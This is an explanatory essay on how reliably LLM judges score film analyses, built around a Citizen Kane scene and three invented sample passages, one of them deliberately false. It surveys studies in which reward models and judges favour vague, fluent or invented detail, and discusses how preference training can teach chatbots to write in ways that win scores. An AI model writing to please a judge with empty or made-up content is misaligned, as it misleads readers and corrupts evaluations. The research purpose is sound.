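# Judging long-form analytic writing by language models: how reliable the scores are, and why fluent generic prose can win

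## What it means to score a film essay

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write film analyses, literary essays and other open-ended commentary. Developers want to know whether a new model does this better than the last one, and customers want to know which model to choose. The usual way to find out is to give several models the same assignments, score the results and rank the models by score.

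Mathematics and code are fairly easy to score because a proof checker or a set of tests can settle whether an answer is right. Fiction is hard to score because readers want different and often conflicting things from it, as the blog post *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* argues, and they share no hidden standard. Film analysis falls in between. It has no answer key, but anyone can go back and look at the film.

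### What a film analysis is for

In *Film Analysis*, a University of Toronto writing guide, James asks students to explain how staging, camerawork, editing, sound and other formal features contribute to a film's meaning. James distinguishes this from reviewing, which reports whether the writer liked the film, and from plot summary, which retells what happened. An analysis must defend a claim with evidence that includes specific examples from the film. According to James, an argument that would apply just as well to the novel a film was based on does not analyse the film as a film.

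*A Film Scholar Teaches Evaluative Writing* (Uhlin, 2021) explains how evaluating a film goes beyond taste. Calling a film boring mostly describes the viewer, so Uhlin instead asks what an element of the film does, and calls this its function. In the opening scene of Jean-Luc Godard's *Vivre sa vie* (1962), a woman named Nana tells her husband that she is leaving him, and the camera stays behind the couple, so the audience sees only the backs of their heads. A viewer who expects to see the lead actress's face may dismiss this as bad filmmaking. On Uhlin's reading, the framing stops the audience from identifying with Nana and signals that she will be hard to understand. Another critic can dispute that reading but not the camera's position, which any rival reading also has to explain.

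### The boarding-house scene in *Citizen Kane*

Orson Welles's *Citizen Kane* (1941) reconstructs the life of a newspaper owner, Charles Foster Kane, from the recollections of people who knew him. One early scene takes place in 1871 at his mother's boarding house in Colorado. According to the plot summary in TCM's *Citizen Kane*, she has become rich from mining shares that a former boarder left her. While the boy plays outside with his sled, she puts a financier named Thatcher in charge of the money, against her husband's wishes, and makes Thatcher the boy's guardian.

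*Cinematography in Citizen Kane* (2024), an analysis on a personal website, times the unbroken shot of the signing at a minute and three quarters. The camera backs away from the boy in the snow, through the window and into the house. The mother and Thatcher sit at a table near the camera, the father stands in the middle distance, and the boy remains visible through the window, very small but clear. Videomaker's *A close reading of "Citizen Kane"* and Ebert's *A Viewer's Companion to Citizen Kane* describe the same backward movement. Ebert also noticed a hat trembling on the table, because someone had to slide the table into place after the camera passed.

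Deep focus keeps the boy clear. Columbia University's *Deep Focus* defines it as the use of wide-angle lenses and small lens openings to keep near and distant planes sharp at once. It was a policy for the whole film, according to the cinematographer, Toland (1941). He wrote in *Realism for Citizen Kane* that he and Welles avoided direct cuts wherever they could and photographed nearly all the interiors at f/8 or smaller, when the usual range was f/2.3 to f/2.8.

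The descriptions do not agree on everything. Hautlieu Creative's *Favorite Scene in Citizen Kane* (2019), a school essay, describes the scene as heavily high-key (lit brightly and evenly), while *Cinematography in Citizen Kane* calls the lighting low-key and shadowy. Perhaps one writer had the snow in mind and the other the room. Either way, the disagreement is a reason to watch the scene again.

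Critics can agree about what is on the screen and still disagree about what it does. Toland considered deep focus realistic, because the eye refocuses so quickly that in effect it sees everything sharply. In *Greatness in the Making*, the director William Friedkin told Feld that the same technique was expressionist, because in life people do not see everything in focus at once. There is no evidence in the film to settle the question, so a judge who marked either view wrong would only be reporting a preference.

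Other readings fit the scene less well. Kreul notes in *Welles Week* that, right after the signing, the mother opens the window her husband has just shut and mentions that she has had the boy's trunk packed for a week. An essay arguing that Thatcher talks a reluctant mother into giving up her son would have to explain the trunk away. Kreul thinks she wants to protect the boy from his father, even if it means losing him, because the actress twice puts herself between the two.

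Scoring an analysis consists largely of decisions that are harder than this one. *Cinematography in Citizen Kane* proposes that the signing shot sets a carefree child against businesslike adults, and also that it makes the audience sift conflicting information, much as the film's reporter does. The first idea seems well supported. The second looks weaker because nothing in the shot conflicts. A boy plays while three adults deal with some papers, and both things are plainly happening. Still, Bordwell (2016) observes in *Welles at 101, KANE at 75 or thereabouts* that Welles's long-held deep images let a viewer's attention move around within the frame, so a fair judge would probably give the second idea some credit, but less than the first.

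### Three passages on one shot

The three passages below are invented. Each is between 70 and 80 words long, so length gives none of them an advantage.

Passage A:

> In this pivotal scene, the film's visual language explores the fragile line between innocence and experience with remarkable subtlety. Every element of the composition works together to deepen the emotional stakes, and the viewer comes to feel the full weight of a decision that will shape everything to follow. It is a moment of quiet devastation, rich in meaning, that lingers in the mind long after the image has faded.

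Passage B:

> The shot starts on the boy in the snow. The camera moves back through the window and into the house, where his mother and Thatcher sit down at a table close to the lens. His father, who objects, stands farther back at first. The boy stays in the window behind them, tiny but in focus, and there is no cut. We watch him play while his mother signs, and he is the only one who does not know about it.

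Passage C:

> Welles builds the scene from increasingly tight close-ups of the mother's hand on the pen, Thatcher's impatient glance and the father's lowered eyes. The window behind them is a white blur, so out of focus that the boy can't be distinguished from the snow. Each cut draws the adults closer together around the table, while the boy has already disappeared from the image before the contract sends him away.

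Passage A is fluent generic prose, which is smooth and well organised but made of statements that would fit many other works equally well. It contains no error, but it could appear unchanged in an essay on *The Godfather*. The substitution test detects this kind of writing by putting in another film's title and checking whether the sentence still stands. Students write shorter versions of it. Alexander College's *Writing a Film Analysis* (2024) quotes "The lighting shows the tone" as not enough, and asks what the lighting is like, what the tone is and how the one shows the other. Passage A is better written but leaves the same kind of question open.

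Passage B has high specificity, meaning that its statements are closely tied to identifiable details of the work. The writing is undistinguished, with short sentences and a point that arrives late. But a reader can check each description against the scene. The last sentence also gives the arrangement a function that a reader could dispute: because the boy stays visible and in focus, the audience can watch his ignorance and the signing together.

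Passage C is as specific as B and much better written, but it is wrong about how Welles shot the scene. The signing happens in a single take, not a chain of close-ups, and the boy is not a blur. The argument has no evidence apart from these false details. Its conclusion, however, is close to one that Videomaker draws from the real shot, that the framing excludes the boy from the adults' decision. A reader who half remembers the film may therefore accept the argument, and the confident detail will make that more likely.

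Specific details can therefore be false, or true without offering any insight. Ebert's trembling hat is specific and true, but by itself it doesn't explain what the scene means. Bordwell thinks critics should ask where a technique came from and then ask "What for?", and a list of accurate details that never addresses the second question is not yet an analysis. It is harder to say whether C should score below A, which teaches the reader nothing. Because C teaches something false, it seems worse for anyone who means to rely on the essay.

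### From one score to a ranking

A judge is the person or model that assigns the score. It can be an expert, such as a film scholar, a general reader, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model instructed to score or compare texts.

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one text on a scale, say 1 to 5, without seeing a rival text. In pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two texts written for the same assignment, and a model's result is the share of comparisons it wins or a rating computed from them. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between chatbot answers, uses pairwise comparison. Passage A might look respectable alone but thin beside B, so the choice of method could affect how it is judged.

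Either method can use a rubric, a set of written criteria for awarding or deducting marks. A rubric might reward a text for naming a detail of staging or camerawork and explaining what it does. Passage B would gain marks under that rule and A would lose them, but C would also gain them unless the rubric required the detail to be true. Criteria can also fail when they don't suit the work being judged. Uhlin proposes effectiveness, originality and complexity as standards for judging films, but notes that complexity is irrelevant to Andy Warhol's *Empire* (1964), an eight-hour shot of the Empire State Building. Essay rubrics carry the same risk when one set of criteria has to cover very different assignments.

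*CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) shows how individual scores become a ranking. The researchers collected the subtitles of 1,012 films in six languages. They gave nine models subtitle tracks from this collection and asked for a brief plot premise, a full synopsis and a one-sentence key message, along with several classification tasks. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored each piece of writing from 1 to 5 against a reference text. The researchers averaged the scores for each kind of writing, then averaged those three results to get a model's narrative score. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 3.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.52. They converted the narrative score to a 0–100 scale by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25, then averaged it with results for genre, audience ratings and the detection of strong language to get an overall score. Gemini leads overall, with 78.04 to GPT-5.6 Sol's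 74.70.

Most of the lead comes from the classification tasks. On the writing alone, the two models are 0.02 points apart, and Sol's synopses score higher (3.40 against 3.34). With margins that small, a slight bias in the judge could determine which model ranks higher.

A film essay is also harder to score than these texts. The judge of a synopsis can check whether an event happens in the film, and it marked 71.1% of the synopses as inventing a major event, which is another form of the fault in passage C. Identifying a film's key message is closer to interpretation, but the judge still has a reference, a single statement averaging 14 words that the researchers took from a website describing film content for parents. A model that drew a different but equally defensible lesson from the film would presumably lose marks. An essay on the boarding-house scene has no such reference, so its score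 depends much more on the judge's own idea of good analysis.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores remain when the judge, the run or the sample of assignments changes. Validity is how well they reflect the quality the evaluator wants to measure.

A judge can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. If it picks passage A over passage B in a hundred comparisons, whatever their order, and a second judge with the same biases does too, the result is consistent, but it is wrong every time if B is the better analysis. Nayeem and colleagues report that a second judge came within one point of the first in 98.4% of cases. This is evidence of reliability, but two judges with a shared bias toward smooth prose could agree just as closely. Reliability still matters, because scores that vary at random cannot track quality either.

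Whether that judge is wrong depends on the assignment. A might be the better choice for the back of a DVD case, where the buyer wants a mood and no spoilers. For analysis as James and Uhlin describe it, B is better because it gives some evidence and some explanation of function, and A gives neither.

Anyone who runs such an evaluation, or has to decide whether to trust one, therefore needs to know whether judges favour texts like A over texts like B, and whether that changes which model looks better. Judges can have this preference without it affecting the ranking. Suppose a judge adds half a point for smooth prose. If all the models write equally smoothly, every score rises by the same amount and the order stays the same. If only one of them does, a model whose essays deserve 3.2 will score 3.7 and overtake a plainer rival that deserves and gets 3.6.

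## Why a judge may prefer the fluent, generic essay

Software was grading student essays long before LLMs existed. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, worked with a group of students to show how poorly that software assessed meaning. Their program, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL), takes up to three keywords and writes grammatical but meaningless sentences full of rare words. Given only the word "privacy", it produced an essay that scored 5.4 out of 6 on MY Access!, a commercial grading product.

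Essay-scoring software of that generation relied on features that tend to accompany good student writing, such as longer words, varied sentences and the outward signs of an argument. BABEL produced these features directly, rather than as a by-product of writing well. Readability formulas have a similar weakness. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), a study of students writing in English as a foreign language, notes that the formulas reward long words and sentences regardless of the writer's competence, and so favour essays written with an LLM's help.

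LLM judges don't seem to make quite that mistake. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) asked the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to rate 30 texts, from novels by Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts. The news reports were the hardest to read by a standard readability formula (US school grade 12.2, against 7.2 for the literary prose), yet the model rated the literary prose higher. Heilig tested whether LLM judges fall for outright nonsense, in an experiment covered later with the other tests of judges. Passage A is a subtler case because its sentences are meaningful and none is wrong. There are four main explanations for why a judge might still prefer it to passage B.

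### A generic claim is hard to refute

To check Passage B's claim that the father stands farther back at first, or that there is no cut, a judge has to rewatch the scene or remember it well. Rewatching can't disprove the claim that the scene is "rich in meaning".

Suppose a judge starts from full marks and deducts a point for each statement it flags as doubtful. Essay B makes about eight checkable statements, all true. If the judge wrongly flags one true statement in ten, the chance that it marks B down at least once is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Essay A makes almost no checkable statements, so its risk is close to zero. A more careful judge would make fewer such errors, but it would still have no reason to mark A down unless its instructions included a penalty for emptiness.

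*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that judges favour vagueness. The study used 100 questions, mostly about language-technology research. A language model rewrote an answer to each so that it made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. A second rewrite restored the specific version, so that both versions came from the same process. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one is that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. Three people compared each pair, and the majority choice became the human verdict.

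The researchers gave these pairs to four reward models. Reward models learn to score answers from people's recorded choices, and developers use them to train chatbots. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose the vague answer more often than people did. These judges' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

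The experiment shows that the judges preferred vague answers, but not why. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the training data penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to falsify, but they did not test this. The vague answers also touch on more aspects of the question, which could explain part of the result. The experiment used factual questions, which are very different from film criticism, and judges that are now more than a year old.

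However, this explanation works only for a judge that checks details or at least treats them as doubtful. A judge that accepts every detail as true has no reason to mark B down and should give passage C a high score.

### Easy reading and the halo effect

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. People tend to treat that ease as a sign of other qualities, such as truth. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, readers were more likely to accept a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" when its colour made it easy to read against the background. Ease also affects liking. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) review studies in which people preferred familiar symbols, typical objects and clear contours. They connect these results to the hedonic fluency model, which holds that the more easily people process something,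 the more they like it.

Passage A is easy to read because its phrases are familiar and each sentence leads smoothly to the next. In B, the reader has to piece together a room from short descriptions before reaching the point. A reader who mistakes ease of reading for quality would choose A.

Most of the laboratory evidence concerns pictures and single statements, but readers of longer prose give reasons consistent with it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compares literary passages by people and by models. General readers often said they chose a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. Expert readers gave credit for concrete observations about a character's motives and wanted to know which details in the text supported them.

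It is less clear whether this applies to LLM judges. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation per word whether a text is easy or hard, so it has no obvious counterpart to a human reader's feeling of ease. LLM judges could still have learned the preference from human ratings that reflected it.

A judge who likes an essay's prose may also score it higher on criteria unrelated to prose. Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that officers who rated a subordinate highly on one quality, such as physique, also rated him highly on intelligence and character, more consistently than seemed plausible. A judge who enjoys passage A might give it four out of five for "use of evidence" even though it cites none.

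The evidence for a halo effect in LLM judges is thin. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a case in which a judge mistook surface richness for substance, but a single case can't show how often this happens. The paper warns that long, well-structured answers full of background can seem to cover a question without addressing what the user needed to know.

### Text that the model finds probable

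Language models offer their own candidate for ease of reading. A model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each one given those before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising the whole text was. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens) ).

If a model assigns the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means predictable text. After "lingers in the mind long after the image has", the word "faded" is easy to guess. After "The boy stays in the window behind them, tiny but", many continuations are possible. Passage A therefore presumably has the lower perplexity, and a judge that favoured probable text would favour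 A.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested for this preference directly in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used a collection of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two answers and a human vote, and sorted the pairs by their difference in perplexity. Most of the models they tested favoured the lower-perplexity answer more than people did, whichever model had written it. Lower-perplexity text may also be better, but a judge that only recognised this would have matched the human votes.

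More probable text does seem to be better for some purposes. *Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, compared perplexity with human ratings in eight datasets. On criteria of textual quality such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.44 for scores the models gave when asked. On step-by-step reasoning, the correlation was only 0.16 for perplexity, compared with 0.39 for models given full scoring instructions. A judge that relied on probability would therefore be right about ordinary prose often enough for people not to notice the reliance, but would fail where the content matters more.

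Both results predate 2025. Wataoka and colleagues could not include GPT-4 in this part of their work because OpenAI did not disclose the necessary probabilities, and the same problem applies to most commercial judges today. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still preferred their own output among the texts most predictable to them, clearly on a coding benchmark but barely on a medical one. This limits how much perplexity can explain. The idea remains plausible but largely untested for current judges of essays.

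### Writers trained to please

The fourth explanation concerns how the model that writes the essay is trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Any feature that raises the score becomes more common in the chatbot's writing, even if nobody meant to encourage it. If reward models favour vague answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found, chatbots will learn to give vague answers. A judge trained on similar choices will then tend to give those answers higher scores.

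Klinge and colleagues argue that this training produces kitsch. They take their criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka, who says that kitsch appeals to emotions almost everyone shares, presents its subject in a conventional and instantly recognisable form, and adds little to what the audience already associates with that subject. Passage A fits this description fairly well. Lost innocence is a stock emotion, and the reader learns nothing about the scene that they could not have guessed from its subject.

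To test whether readers notice, the researchers had GPT-4o reduce each of ten prize-winning short stories to a premise, then write a new story of the same length from that premise alone. They showed the pairs to 101 people without revealing who had written what. Readers enjoyed the GPT-4o story more in 67% of the ratings. Those who understood kitsch as emotionally charged content picked the GPT-4o story as the kitschier one in 85.1% of ratings, compared with 31.8% for those who understood it as bad art.

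Seventeen readers defined kitsch as writing that is easy to read and instantly accessible. When they judged the GPT-4o story to be the kitschier of a pair, the estimated probability that they enjoyed it more was 80%, compared with 52% when they judged the human story kitschier. This is a correlation in a small group, but the hedonic fluency model would predict it.

The experiment supports the claim that generic writing can please people more than distinctive writing. It doesn't show that preference training is responsible, because it didn't compare the model with a version from before that training. The design may also have made the GPT-4o stories more generic. One human story has a drunk father on a park bench, with a bottle in the fraying pocket of his denim jacket. The premise given to GPT-4o mentions only a parent's guilt over a tragic loss, negligence and substance abuse, so the model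 had to invent the details. Enjoying a story also differs from judging an analysis, where a reader who wants information may have less patience with stock emotion.

### When invented detail wins

All four explanations predict an advantage for passage A. Research on judge biases has also documented an opposite bias, towards specific detail. *OffsetBias* (2024) calls it concreteness bias, the tendency to find a response more credible because it contains specifics such as numbers, technical terms or citations. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) warns that a judge may reward such details without checking whether they are true, and so encourage models to invent them.

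Passage C is written to exploit concreteness bias. Its brief description of Thatcher's impatient glance and the blurred white window sounds as if the writer has just watched the scene. A judge with this bias would place C above A and probably above B, whose details are as specific but less vivid.

The strength of the bias depends on the judge. Gu and colleagues tested several models on pairs of answers in which the worse one had the more impressive details. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose correctly in 64% of 28 trials, GPT-4 Turbo in 89% and DeepSeek R1 in all of them. That is too few trials for the exact figures to mean much, but the stronger models clearly resisted the bias better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) still has a category for it, and *BiasScope* (2026) describes a preference for answers that look more precise even when the precision is false.

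A film essay is probably a harder test than these pairs. A strong model may know enough about *Citizen Kane* to recognise that the signing is a single take. It is much less likely to know the camera positions in a minor film that few critics have described, and the only way to catch false details there is to check them against the film.

A judge that goes by appearances could have both vagueness bias and concreteness bias, even though the two seem contradictory. The vague answers in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues looked comprehensive, and answers with invented details look expert.

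### What judges notice and what they reward

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps that a single score combines. A judge has to notice that one text is more specific than another, then decide how much that matters. The researchers gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and asked which answer was better overall. In separate calls, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including specificity, fluency and factual accuracy. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a response only if it stayed the same.

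Judges had little trouble noticing which answer was more specific. Across the whole collection, even judges that chose different winners agreed about this 89.7% of the time. In one pair of answers about home workouts, all 19 judges in the main analysis found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent response on insight found answer A more insightful. Even so, 8 judges chose A as the winner and 11 chose B.

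This also tests for a halo effect. If judges credited their overall favourite with every quality, judges with different favourites would disagree on each quality. But judges who choose the same winner agree on specificity 92.6% of the time, only three points more often than judges who choose different winners. On factual accuracy, agreement falls from 86.9% with the same winner to 64.2% with different winners. A halo could cause that drop if each judge credits its favourite with better facts, but the judges may equally have disagreed about the facts first and chosen different winners as a result.

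It is harder to tell how much judges reward specificity. Each dataset marks one answer as better, based on human choices, AI choices or a benchmark's own criteria. The first column of figures below shows how often the answer with more of an attribute was the one marked better. The second shows each attribute's weight, relative to an average of 1, in a statistical model that predicts each judge's own choices from its attribute judgments.

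| Attribute | Recorded winner had more of it | Weight in the judges' own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 78.8% | 3.94 |
| Fluency | 72.5% | 0.78 |
| Insightfulness | 69.7% | 1.36 |
| Assertiveness | 64.9% | 0.64 |
| Depth | 64.7% | 0.27 |
| Elaboration | 64.7% | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 64.1% | 0.59 |

In these datasets, the more specific answer is rated better more often than not. That counts against any simple claim that evaluation favours generic text, although more assertive and more elaborate answers are rated better just as often, and neither quality is a virtue in itself. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each covers a different set of pairs.

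The low weight of 0.59 suggests that specificity has little influence of its own on the judges. But the weights show only how strongly an attribute affects the judges, not whether they reward or punish it. Some of the influence of specificity is also counted under closely related attributes. A judge that responds to "informativeness" (weight 1.00) or "detail level" (0.65) is partly responding to specificity.

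If judges treat film essays as they treat these answers, nearly all of them would see that passage B is more specific than A. Their verdict would then depend largely on whether they took "the fragile line between innocence and experience" for insight, which carries more than twice the weight of specificity. The judges' answers already contained much of what a better verdict requires. When Cao and colleagues kept the attribute judgments fixed and refitted only the weights to match recorded winners, average agreement with the recorded winners on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

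### What a model says it values

Moëll tested whether a judge's explanations reveal its priorities, using DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. The reasoning contained praise for craft, depth and a distinctive voice, and often for precise vocabulary in particular. Moëll then damaged one feature at a time in five famous passages, by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. In the version of Morrison's *Beloved* with weakened vocabulary, for example, the house at number 124 is "mean" instead of "spiteful".

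Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by an average of only 0.41 points on a ten-point scale, despite the praise for word choice. Removing sensory details, metaphors and concrete images lowered them by 0.56. Rewriting the passage in a neutral, generic voice lowered them by 2.34, and breaking up its sentence structure by 2.78. A second model, QwQ, showed the same broad pattern in a single run, with a larger drop for the generic voice (4.50 points).

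The result is mixed evidence that a judge would prefer the generic essay. A judge that takes more than two points off for a generic voice might also mark passage A down for its clichés. But the loss of concrete imagery, which is the closest of these changes to a loss of specificity, made little difference. The change that lowered the score most gave the text short, broken sentences, and passage B is written in short sentences. A judge with these sensitivities could mark B down for its style and take few points off A for having nothing concrete in it.

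Five passages of fiction can't settle how models judge criticism, and the changes varied in size. In the first part of the study, DeepSeek R1 identified four of the five literary texts by author or title, so its scores may partly reflect reputation. The study had no human comparison, and people might react to the same changes in much the same way. Still, vocabulary had only a small effect on the score despite the praise it received, which is a good reason not to accept a judge's explanation as proof of what it rewarded.

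### Which form of the claim survives

Judges do not consistently prefer generic essays to specific ones. Specific answers win more often than they lose in the datasets that Cao and colleagues collected. LLM judges are also good at telling which of two texts is more specific, and the two models Moëll tested penalised a generic voice heavily.

The evidence suggests that judges detect specificity but do not reliably reward it for its own sake, and that they may reward it without checking whether the details are true. A fluent, generic essay can therefore win if it seems comprehensive or insightful and the more specific essay is plainly written. This evidence is reasonably good for reward models and LLM judges from 2025, but weaker for the strongest current models, which few of these experiments included.

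Of the three passages, B is therefore the most at risk. It could lose to A on style and to C on both style and vividness, although only B tells the reader something true about how the scene works.

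## Choosing the judges: experts, general readers or language models

Whether passage B loses to A or C depends partly on who judges them. A film scholar may remember that the signing is a single take and reject C. A general reader may never have seen *Citizen Kane*. An LLM judge usually receives only the essay and can't check the shot. The best comparisons of these judges concern fiction, poetry, school essays and law, so their results don't apply directly to film analysis.

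### What trained readers and general readers prefer

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared expert and general readers. The 28 experts came from leading US creative-writing programmes. The 516 general readers had college degrees and took part through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research.

The researchers chose 50 well-known authors, from Virginia Woolf to Han Kang. For each one, three of the trained writers and three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. All worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage. Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing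 who had written what, and no trained reader judged their own work. The readers chose the better-written passage and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. They explained each choice in two or three sentences.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, where a value above 1 favours the AI passages and a value below 1 favours the human ones. For writing quality the ratio was 0.13 among trained readers (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28) and 1.82 among general readers (1.53 to 2.15). It is easy to misread these figures as ratios of votes. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, and with only two options the second is the inverse of the first. If p is the share of choices that go to AI,

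odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]².

A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that the experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, a strong preference for human writing. The general readers' ratio of 1.82 means that they chose it about 57% of the time, a mild preference for AI. When judging closeness to the author's style, the experts again favoured the human passages (0.16), while the general readers had no clear preference (1.06).

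The experts also agreed with one another about writing quality more than the general readers did. Kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. With so many general readers, their average preference for AI is still a solid result, but one reader's choice is almost no help in predicting another's.

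In a second stage, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups now preferred the AI passages.

| Writing quality | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbots: odds ratio | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Share of choices for AI | 27% | 57% |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
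| Fine-tuned model: odds ratio | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Share of choices for AI | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Part of the explanation seems to be that fine-tuning removed habits the experts disliked. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the ordinary chatbot passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first stage, experts chose passages less often when the detector scored them as more machine-like. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that effect before fine-tuning and a statistically insignificant 1.3% afterwards.

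A follow-up from January 2026, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reports the results as majority verdicts. The majority of experts chose the human text in 82.7% of the original pairs, compared with 44.0% for a panel drawn from 131 general readers. Majority voting can account for why the expert figure is higher than the 73% implied by the odds ratio. If three readers each independently choose the human passage 73% of the time, their majority will choose it about 82% of the time. The follow-up used the same 28 experts and pairs, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

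The experts wrote longer explanations of their choices than the general readers did (126 words on average, against 79) and quoted the text more often. Two experts who judged the same pair of passages often named the same strength or flaw. In an imitation of the French writer Annie Ernaux, for instance, both objected that the passage explained too much. In another pair, an expert praised a passage's idiosyncratic voice for showing what the character was like, while a general reader found that passage hard to grasp and preferred the clearer one.

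These experts would probably reject Passage A because it is full of the stock phrases they disliked, while a general reader might well choose it for its flow. It is less clear how the experts would judge B and C. They know how to judge prose but not necessarily how Welles shot a scene, and C has the better prose. The fine-tuning result adds to this worry, because a judge who relies on recognizing bad writing has much less evidence to use once a model stops writing in clichés.

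### An earlier result from poetry

Porter and Machery compared poems by ChatGPT with poems by famous poets in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry...* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024). According to a Nature Asia press release, 696 people rated the poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who knew nothing about the authorship rated the AI poems higher. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts find the AI poems easier to understand and mistake the complexity of the human ones for incoherence.

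The computer scientist Ernest Davis titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). *Technologies of Literature*, by literary scholars, disputes the inference rather than the data. It argues that the experiment showed only that people who read little poetry prefer formulaic, unintimidating poems to difficult ones. That seems right, and their preferences are still worth knowing if they are the audience, but it would be a mistake to treat their ratings as a general measure of poetic quality.

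### Where LLM judges agree with people

The strongest recent evidence for LLM judges comes from school exams. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, collected 32,534 answers to mock versions of GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in most of the UK take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The researchers gave each model the question, the mark scheme and the answer, with a one-line instruction to mark it, and used the lowest reasoning setting available.

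They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. In English, the two examiners' agreement with each other was 0.65, while the best model, GPT-5.5, had an average agreement of 0.75 with them. The best models also agreed more closely with the examiners than the examiners did with each other in maths (0.86 against 0.84) and science (0.74 against 0.69).

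A model can agree with examiners better than they agree with each other if its marks contain less random error. Suppose two examiners' marks each combine a shared judgment with independent random error. If their marks correlate at r, a judge that reproduced the shared judgment exactly would correlate with each examiner at √r, or about 0.81 when r = 0.65. Fox and colleagues' statistic is not quite a correlation, but the same reasoning applies. GPT-5.5 could therefore score 0.75 by marking more consistently than a single examiner, even if its criteria for a good essay were no better than theirs.

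The English result is based on 899 answers to only eight questions. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the data, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, it is a good result for LLM judges, and the models tested are newer than those in most of the critical studies.

Agreement on fiction is lower. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction to a prompt and vote for the stories they like. In each pair, the more popular story had clearly more votes despite being posted later, and the researchers balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among the judges without special training, choosing the more popular story 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Models trained on 43,827 other pairs from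 the forum reached 78%.

The trained models had learned one audience's preferences for one kind of story. When Fein and colleagues tested their best one on five other collections, mostly of edited or AI-written text and several with expert labels, it scored between 47% and 67%, with four of the five results close to chance. Both the texts and the judges were different, so either could explain the drop. A model trained on popular film reviews would probably have a similar problem judging analysis.

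### Where they disagree

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and had five language models write another 100 to the same kind of prompts. People and an LLM judge then rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without being told which were human. The human raters found little difference, giving the AI stories significantly higher ratings only for authenticity and elaboration. The LLM judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities.

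The judge also gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, fluency, originality and three other qualities. This matters more for a ranking than the judge's preference for AI text, because identical scores can't show which of the five models writes best.

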